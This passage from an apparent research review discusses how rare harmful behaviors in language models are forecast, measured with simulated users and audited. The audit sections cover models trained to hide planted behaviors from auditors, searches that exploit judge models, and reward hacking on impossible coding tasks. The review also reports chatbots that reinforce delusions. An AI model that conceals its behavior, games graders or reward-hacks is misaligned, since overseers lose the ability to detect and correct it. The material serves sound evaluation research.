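In all these experiments, the test queries and the "deployment" queries came from the same generated collection. This guarantees that the two sets are similar, but a developer can't assume that real queries will resemble the test queries. Jones and colleagues suggest taking test queries from past usage or a small beta test, but note that attackers adapt to a model and people find new uses for it.

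A representative sample can also miss a small group of users. If 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania, a random sample of 1,000 users has about a 50% chance of including none of them. The ten highest scores would then come from other people's queries, which may be weak evidence of how the model treats this group.

The forecast also fails if the most dangerous queries differ in kind from the rest. Suppose that in the earlier example, one query in 100,000 belongs to a group with an elicitation probability of 50%. There is a 99% chance that the 1,000 test queries include none from this group, so the forecast for a million queries would still be 0.3%. But a million queries would contain about ten from the group, and the true worst-query risk would be 50%. No method that uses only the 1,000 test queries could detect this.

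The results also don't cover the largest deployments. The researchers extended their forecasts by at most three orders of magnitude, while going from 1,000 queries to a billion takes six. They expect the method to work for longer forecasts because these require only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. This is plausible if the line stays straight, but they haven't tested it, and in one of their experiments the forecasts overestimated the risk more the further they extended.

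The last difficulty is measuring the elicitation probabilities when a rubric defines the behavior, because most sampled responses will score zero. Jones and colleagues suggest importance sampling for this. Transluce's propensity bound applies that idea to a single prompt, so a tester could calculate it for every query in a representative sample. But if the bound was further below the true probability for some queries than for others, the fitted line could have the wrong slope.

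### Combining forecasts with directed search

Forecasting depends on a test sample that reveals the shape of the tail, and searching depends on whether the searcher can reach the important triggers. Either condition can fail without the other. In the example with a hidden group of dangerous queries, a forecast misses the group, but an investigator model could find it without waiting for a user to write one of those queries. The developer could then search usage logs for similar queries to estimate how common they are. The same step would make WeirdChat's entries more informative, because the catalog gives the rate of a behavior on particular prompts but not how often people write those prompts.

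Forecasts can also help decide which model should write the attack queries. Jones and colleagues compared Claude 3.5 Haiku with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which wrote better queries but was assumed to cost 10 to 100 times as much. They used 100 to 1,000 queries from each model to forecast which would find the more dangerous query for the same budget. The forecast was right in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that won more often. When the two outcomes differed by a factor of more than 100, it was right 79% of the time.

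After release, a developer could keep measuring elicitation probabilities on real queries and update the forecast as use grows. Jones and colleagues point out that this makes mismatches between test and deployment queries less of a problem and lets the developer check whether the tail still follows the line.

### Measuring behavior with simulated users

Another approach is to measure how models treat an important group of users. On August 31, 2026, Transluce published an evaluation of how chatbots respond to people with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. In it, 157 simulated users held more than 50,000 conversations with 77 variants of models that eight developers released between May 2024 and July 2026. The conversations contain over a million messages, or about 20 each, so the evaluation can detect behavior that develops over many exchanges.

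Automated judges scored each conversation for 14 behaviors, which Transluce defined with a working group of more than 30 clinical experts. Half have well-understood effects on people in crisis, while the others are less clear-cut, such as helping with creative writing that may be about the user's own suicide.

To make the simulated users more realistic, OpenAI and Anthropic looked for patterns in real conversations and gave Transluce anonymized descriptions of those patterns, but not the conversations themselves, according to Axios' *Study* (2026). Outside researchers rarely get this kind of information about *u(x)*.

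The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of the simulated conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Transluce found almost no cases in which recent models endorsed or facilitated suicide, and these models more often helped users reach human support. Digital Trends' *AI chatbots are safer than before* reports that models from Chinese developers did worse overall. They reinforced delusions more often and rarely tried to direct users to other people.

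Most of the remaining problems arise when a model treats the user's situation as a practical task. For example, recent models still sometimes help write farewell notes. Axios also reports that helpful and harmful behavior increasingly appear in the same response, so a model may urge the user to seek support and then provide harmful material.

Because the same simulated users talked to every model, the differences between models are more informative than the rates themselves. One weakness of the comparison with older models is that Transluce could test them only through developer interfaces. The chatbot apps that most people used no longer offer these models and may have had other safeguards. For current models, Transluce compared the apps with the developer interfaces and found that the apps were not generally safer, apart from showing banners with crisis resources.

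Transluce designed many of the simulated users as difficult edge cases, so the average rate gives these cases more weight than they have in real use. A rate of 36% therefore doesn't mean that 36% of real users in crisis would have their delusions reinforced. To estimate the rate among real users, we would have to weight each simulated user by the number of people who resemble them. Applying the unweighted rates of 2% to 36% to 700,000 people a week gives between 14,000 and 252,000 people. The result depends heavily on the model, and neither number is a reliable estimate.

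An average score on OpenAI's own test set, MentalHealthBench, also can't serve as an estimate for ordinary use. Emergencies make up 28.3% of its 1,215 synthetic conversations, which makes failures easier to measure, but its creators warn that the mix of topics doesn't reflect how often each topic comes up in ChatGPT, as Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental* reports.

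The near absence of explicit encouragement of suicide also doesn't rule out a low rate of it in any one variant. The 50,000 conversations were spread over 77 variants, or about 650 per variant on average. If none of the 650 showed the behavior and the conversations were independent, the variant's true rate with these simulated users could still be as high as about 1 in 200. The uncertainty is larger than this because the conversations reuse the same 157 users.

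## Checking that a discovered behavior is real and realistic

A high success rate or a long catalog of discovered behaviors means little if the responses don't show those behaviors. We also learn almost nothing about the target model from a correctly labeled response if the prompt asked for the behavior outright. A reported discovery can be wrong for several reasons, and most studies check for only some of them.

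### How a reported discovery can be wrong

The judge can misread the response. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, used a published sycophancy benchmark whose scorer looks for apologetic language. A model that apologizes to an insistent user and then repeats its correct answer could count as sycophantic, so they added a language-model judge to check whether the answer had changed. In one of their own tests, by contrast, the model running the test wrote its commands as plain text, so there was no conversation to judge, but the test still got the lowest possible score, as if the target had behaved well.

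A search can learn to exploit mistakes by the model that scores its results, as when ARCA found text that fooled a toxicity classifier. The investigator paper has a similar weakness in its misconceptions and aberrant-behavior tasks, where Li and colleagues used Llama-3.1 8B both as the target and as the judge that supplied the training reward. A response that the judge wrongly accepts as an example of the behavior earns the same reward as a real example. The paper's average judge scores come from the same model, so they can't be used to detect these errors.

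Some prompts tell the target almost exactly what to say. For example, one of the printed prompts for harmful requests tells the target to start its reply with the exact opening that the investigator was trying to elicit. A tester could check for this by replacing the harmful text in the prompt with something harmless. If the target repeats that too, its original response shows only that it follows instructions.

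A discovery can also fail to recur when the tester samples more responses, because a string that the target always produces under greedy decoding may be rare under sampling. For one investigator, Li and colleagues report an average log likelihood of −0.10 on the harmful strings. If that is the log likelihood of the whole string, sampling would reproduce a typical string about 90% of the time. If it is an average per token, sampling would reproduce a 20-token string in full only about 14% of the time.

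Rewording the prompt is a harder test. Suppose a prompt leads to harmful advice in 60% of responses, but 20 paraphrases of it never do. The failure is real, but it depends on a particular phrase, and few users will run into it.

Finally, a real user might never write the prompt. Li and colleagues describe their successful prompts as natural language, unlike those from GCG. But one of the printed prompts from their later rounds ends by repeating "exact same words" four times, and another misspells "exactly" twice. These prompts are easier to understand than a typical GCG string, but they still don't look like ordinary messages.

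### The checks behind four methods

The table compares how four studies checked their findings. "Unclear" means that the public descriptions of the June 2025 propensity study are too short to tell. Those descriptions are a talk by Schwettmann and a summary that Transluce published on the talent page of the mathematics video channel 3Blue1Brown.

| Check | ARCA (2023) | Investigator paper (2025) | Propensity study (June 2025) | WeirdChat (2026) |
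|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Yes, for every returned pair | Yes, for harmful strings | No, uses written criteria | No, uses rubrics |
| Likelihood of the response | Part of the search objective | Yes, for exact strings | Yes, in the propensity bound | Not reported |
| Judge scores | Toxicity and language scores for single tokens | Llama-3.1 8B and a GPT-4-based grader | Yes | Gemma 4 31B, with yes/no questions |
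| Human review | Researchers read selected pairs and 100 GPT-3 outputs | Selected examples only | Unclear | Several rounds of labeling to correct the rubrics |
| Resampling | Not reported | Not reported | Unclear | Yes, many responses per pattern |
| Rewording | Not reported | Not reported | Preliminary work that varies features of the prompts | Not reported in the main text |
| Transfer to other models | 100 prompts, from GPT-2 to GPT-3 | Yes, to three larger models | Unclear, though several models served as targets | Not reported in the main text |
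| Realism ratings | Probability under GPT-3 and the researchers' own judgment | Probability under the target, but no ratings | Unclear | Not reported in the main text |

Human review in WeirdChat is more thorough than in the two earlier papers, but people can't have read all 175,000 transcripts in the catalog, so most labels still depend on the judge.

The biggest gap is in testing whether a behavior persists when the prompt is reworded. WeirdChat's patterns partly fill this gap, because each one groups many similar prompts that produced the behavior. But Chowdhury and colleagues built the patterns from successful transcripts, so a pattern doesn't show how many similar prompts failed.

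Testing whether a prompt transfers to other models mainly helps to show whether it relies on a quirk of the model it was optimized against. Transfer is less useful for checking whether a finding is genuine. A real failure may occur in only one model because of something in its training data, and an explicit instruction to produce the behavior may work on many models.

### Exact strings and rubrics

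Anyone with the same weights can easily verify an exact match by running the prompt with greedy decoding and comparing the output with the specified text, without needing a judge. However, the match shows only that the target produced those words. If a user types a threat and asks the target to repeat it, the reply isn't a threat. Jones and colleagues banned prompts that shared a token with the output, but they still had to read the results to see which ones revealed a real problem.

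A rubric lets the tester check directly for the harm, such as whether a response recommends that the user injure themselves. But verifying a success then requires judging whether the response fits the description, so the tester has to trust the judge model or pay people to read transcripts.

In the investigator paper's harmful-request task, a compliant opening is easy to check but harmless in itself, so Li and colleagues also required the target to continue after it and included a judge's score in the reward. Both additions made the task a better measure of harm, but they also made the result harder to verify.

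### Tests with a planted behavior

These checks don't show which behaviors the search missed. To find that out, researchers need a model whose problems they already know. In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a hidden behavior, and another team tries to find it without knowing what it is. In a 2025 game organized by Anthropic researchers, three of four human teams found the hidden objective. But people can't repeat a game once they know the answer, and expert auditors are scarce.

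In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), language-model agents took the place of the human teams. An agent can start from the same state as often as the researchers like, so they can measure its average success. Anthropic tested three agents:

- An investigator agent played the game from the human trial, using chat, interpretability tools and a search of the target's training data. It succeeded in 13% of attempts, often because it fixated on an early hypothesis. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised this to 42%.
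- An evaluation agent wrote tests for a given behavior. In 88% of runs, its test distinguished a model with the planted behavior from one without it. Most of the failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviors.
- A red-teaming agent held hundreds of conversations to look for anything concerning. It found 7 of 10 planted behaviors, but a person had to review the many transcripts it produced.

The evaluation agent's test is the most useful for detecting false discoveries because it includes a model without the behavior. The red-teaming result shows how many planted behaviors the agent found, but not how many of its other findings were mistakes.

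Anthropic warns that it used the auditing game both to develop the investigator agent and to test it. Suppose researchers try 20 versions of an agent's instructions on one model and keep the version that finds the hidden goal most often. Some of the improvement may come from instructions that happen to suit that goal, and the agent may do no better on another model. Anthropic took steps to limit this problem but says the results may still be unrepresentative.

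### AuditBench

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released 56 models with planted behaviors, while earlier studies had offered only a handful. They trained four versions of Llama 3.3 70B for each of 14 behaviors, including flattery, hidden support for Russia's geopolitical interests and fake solutions to programming problems. The four versions combine two ways of planting the behavior with two ways of training the model not to admit it.

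To plant a behavior by demonstration, the researchers trained the model on 3,000 conversations in which an assistant shows the behavior, along with 3,000 ordinary ones. Alternatively, they trained it on 40,000 invented documents describing evaluations in which a fictional AI called PRISM-4 showed the behavior. During an audit, the model's instructions say that it is PRISM-4 but don't mention the behavior.

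Many of these models readily confessed when asked. The researchers therefore used an automated attack to collect confessions and had another model rewrite them to remove the revealing parts. They trained half of the models to imitate the rewritten answers with SFT and the other half with Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), which also penalizes the original confessions and was better at preventing new ones.

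The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It questioned the target until it had written 25,000 tokens, then made ten guesses about the hidden behavior. An audit succeeded if another language model graded at least one guess as correct. The researchers compared 13 sets of tools and ran 16 audits of each model with each set, or 896 audits per set. The table gives the overall success rates they report for nine of the sets.

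| Tools added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Text completion, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| User-message sampling, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three techniques, without the helper model | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Results from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Steering the target toward honesty | 22.3% |

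In text completion, the target continues raw text instead of answering a chat message. In user-message sampling, it writes what a user might say next. Prefilling forces it to begin its reply with words the agent chooses. All three techniques helped a lot when a second model wrote a varied set of prompts and ran the target on all of them, but none helped when the agent had to use them on its own. In two thirds of the audits that offered text completion, the agent never tried it.

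Tools that read or change the target's internal activations had mixed results, and which tool looks best depends on how the researchers made the test model. On models trained with documents and SFT, the five tools averaged 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. On models trained with KTO, they did about four percentage points worse than chat alone. This partly conflicts with Anthropic's 2025 result, in which interpretability tools were key to winning the auditing game.

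Some tools produced false leads. Targets steered toward honesty often reported problems they didn't have, and the agent wasted effort investigating them. Petri holds many conversations with the target and passes on the most concerning ones. It helped the agent identify a model that defers to users even when they are wrong, raising successes from 17 to 41 out of 64 audits. But for a model with a strong concern for animal welfare, Petri's results lowered successes from 60 to 37 out of 64. The agent relied on those results instead of exploring for itself. When Petri's summaries described a model that grows more enthusiastic during a conversation, the agent misread this as sycophancy.

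These success rates don't measure how often an auditor reports something false. An agent with nine wrong guesses and one right one gets full credit. A guess scored as wrong may also be true, because Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove the odd behaviors that Llama already had.

The benchmark also reduces, but doesn't eliminate, the overlap between the models used for development and testing. The researchers set aside 12 of the 56 models, covering six behaviors, for developing their tools, but the overall success rates apparently include these 12. One of the paper's two examples of a tool being decisive, on a model that is skeptical of AI regulation, also comes from this group. All 12 development models were trained with SFT, which may be one reason several tools worked worse on the KTO models.

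AuditBench tests whether agents can work out what a behavior is, so it doesn't directly test Transluce's trained investigators, which start with a description of the behavior and have to find a prompt that triggers it. An agent could guess the behavior correctly without finding a realistic trigger. It's also possible for an investigator to find many triggers for a behavior that nobody else would have thought to look for.

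### Planted behaviors and ordinary training

Planted behaviors may be easier to find than those that arise in ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues note that fine-tuning a model on one narrow subject leaves traces of that subject in its activations. Training can also leave traces in the text the model generates. Text completion with a helper model succeeded in 86.6% of audits of models trained with documents and SFT, and in 82.6% when KTO replaced SFT. A model trained on 40,000 documents about its own behavior may reproduce parts of them.

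Something similar happened with a model that gives only positive feedback to people who say they work at Anthropic. Chat alone rarely revealed this behavior. When the agent had the model write user messages, some of the invented users claimed to work at Anthropic. This clue led the agent to the behavior in 14 of 16 audits of the version trained on demonstrations. A behavior that emerged from trillions of tokens of varied training data would probably not leave such an obvious clue.

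In other ways, planted behaviors may be harder to find. The AuditBench models were trained to resist questions about their behavior. As far as anyone knows, the WeirdChat models weren't trained to hide the catalog's behaviors, which were hard to find mainly because few prompts trigger them. But several AuditBench behaviors, such as flattery, appear in ordinary conversation, so an auditor that does well on them hasn't shown that it can find a trigger that works once in a million prompts.

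Difficulty varies widely even within AuditBench. The average success rate across tools was 51.3% on models trained with documents and SFT but 22.2% on models trained with demonstrations and KTO. On the second group, no tool improved on chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which group is more like a future model with a real problem, so Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on many kinds of models.

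Some evidence comes from behaviors that nobody planted. Anthropic used its agents while auditing Claude Opus 4, and the red-teaming agent found behaviors that the company later described in the model's published assessment. But nobody has a complete list of that model's behaviors, so we can't calculate what share the agent found. PosteriorBench measures natural but rare behaviors by drawing a billion responses from a small model, which gives a known answer without planting anything. This is practical only for small models and a limited set of prompts.

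### How the auditor's context changes the result

The same auditor can reach different conclusions about the same target depending on what else it has read. To test this, Slater and colleagues used Petri, in which an auditor model invents a scenario, plays everyone except the target, and tries to elicit a given behavior. Judge models then score the conversation from 1 to 10. All the scenarios involved a target working as a coding agent, and the researchers studied three behaviors:

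- **Harmful compliance:** following harmful instructions that appear among ordinary tasks.
- **Reward hacking:** using unintended workarounds to "complete" an impossible coding task.
- **Sycophancy:** supporting a bad code change when the user insists.

GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5 audited two target models, Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Each auditor received either no extra material, a real open-source codebase for inspiration, or records of how the target had behaved on a related benchmark. The researchers ran 20 audits for each combination and averaged the scores of three judges. The table gives the average scores for reward hacking.

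| Auditor | Target | No extra material | Codebase | Benchmark records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |

To combine the pairs, the researchers estimated how much each resource changed the odds of scoring above any given level. The codebase multiplied these odds by 0.28 (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 0.52), and the benchmark records multiplied them by 24.7 (12.4 to 49.2). If half of the audits scored above 5 with no extra material, about 22% would do so with the codebase and about 96% with the records. Neither resource had a consistent effect on the other two behaviors.

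The records seem to have helped mainly by giving the auditor a better description of reward hacking and how to provoke it, rather than by teaching it the target's habits, as Slater and colleagues had expected. The records came with the abstract of the benchmark's paper, and in a follow-up experiment, giving the auditor only this abstract produced most of the increase. When the researchers repeated the test with another team's scenarios for the same behavior, the records made no clear difference, while a library of codebases still lowered the scores in three of four pairs.

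The drop in reward hacking with the codebase is harder to interpret. The codebase may have limited the auditor to scenarios that were poor at eliciting reward hacking, in which case the low scores understate the problem. It may also have made the scenarios more realistic. A target might take shortcuts in a toy exercise that it wouldn't take in a real project, so the high scores without a codebase would overstate the problem. The judges' realism ratings fit this second explanation, since they rose by more than a point in the two pairs with Grok as auditor, where reward hacking fell most. But both explanations could be true, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

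The realism ratings are weak evidence. Slater and colleagues measured agreement using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.63 to 0.75 for the behavior scores but at most 0.15 for realism. They attribute the low figure to most scenarios getting similar ratings, since alpha tends to be low when ratings vary little. Even so, such ratings can hardly distinguish one scenario from another. The study had no human judges, so it's unknown whether people would find the scenarios realistic.

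### Comparing models

These results make small differences between models hard to trust. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the auditor and no extra material, DeepSeek V4 Flash averaged 5.7 for sycophancy and Grok 4.5 averaged 3.4, so DeepSeek looked clearly worse. With the codebase, DeepSeek averaged 4.1 and Grok averaged 5.0. The second difference could be due to chance, but a developer who ran only that version would have no reason to prefer Grok.

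Scores also depend on which model is the auditor. With no extra material, Grok 4.5 scored 1.7 for reward hacking when the auditor was GPT-5.6 Sol and 4.8 when it was another copy of Grok. Slater and colleagues recommend trying several auditor models before the main study. If a ranking changes with the auditor, neither version should be treated as a finding about the targets alone.

Giving every model the same starting instructions doesn't fully solve this. In a comparison that included OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, Anthropic cautioned that average scores depended heavily on what its "fairly arbitrary" set of 250 starting instructions covered. A model with one serious weakness will look bad if 50 of those instructions involve it and good if none do.

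### What a failed search says about safety

How much a failed search should reassure a developer depends on how often that search finds a behavior that is present. Call this rate *s*, and let *π* be the probability, before the search, that the model has the behavior. If the search never raises false alarms, the probability after it finds nothing is

$$P(\text{present} \mid \text{nothing found}) = \frac{\pi(1-s)}{1-\pi s}$$

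The table uses success rates from AuditBench and assumes that the behavior was as likely to be present as absent.

| Audit | *s* | Probability that the behavior is present after a failed audit |
|---|---|---|
| Average across tools, hardest group of models | 22.2% | 44% |
| Chat alone, all models | 35.5% | 39% |
| Best tool, all models | 58.0% | 30% |
| Best tool, easiest group of models | 86.6% | 12% |

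Repeating an audit helps little when the auditor finds some behaviors almost every time and others almost never. With chat alone, the AuditBench agent found the concern for animal welfare in 94% of audits, but on one model it found the skepticism of AI regulation in only 6%. If a model is equally likely to have either behavior, one audit succeeds half the time. A second audit raises the success rate only to 56%, compared with 75% if each audit had an independent 50% chance of success. Switching tools helps more. On that same model, an auditor using prefilling with a helper model found the skepticism in 15 of 16 audits.

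A developer could also test the search itself. For example, before relying on a search that found no encouragement of self-harm, they could plant a rare version of that behavior in a copy of the model and run the same search on the copy. If the search misses the planted behavior, the original result is weak evidence of safety. If the search finds it, the original result is more reassuring, provided the planted trigger is about as rare and as hard to guess as a natural one.
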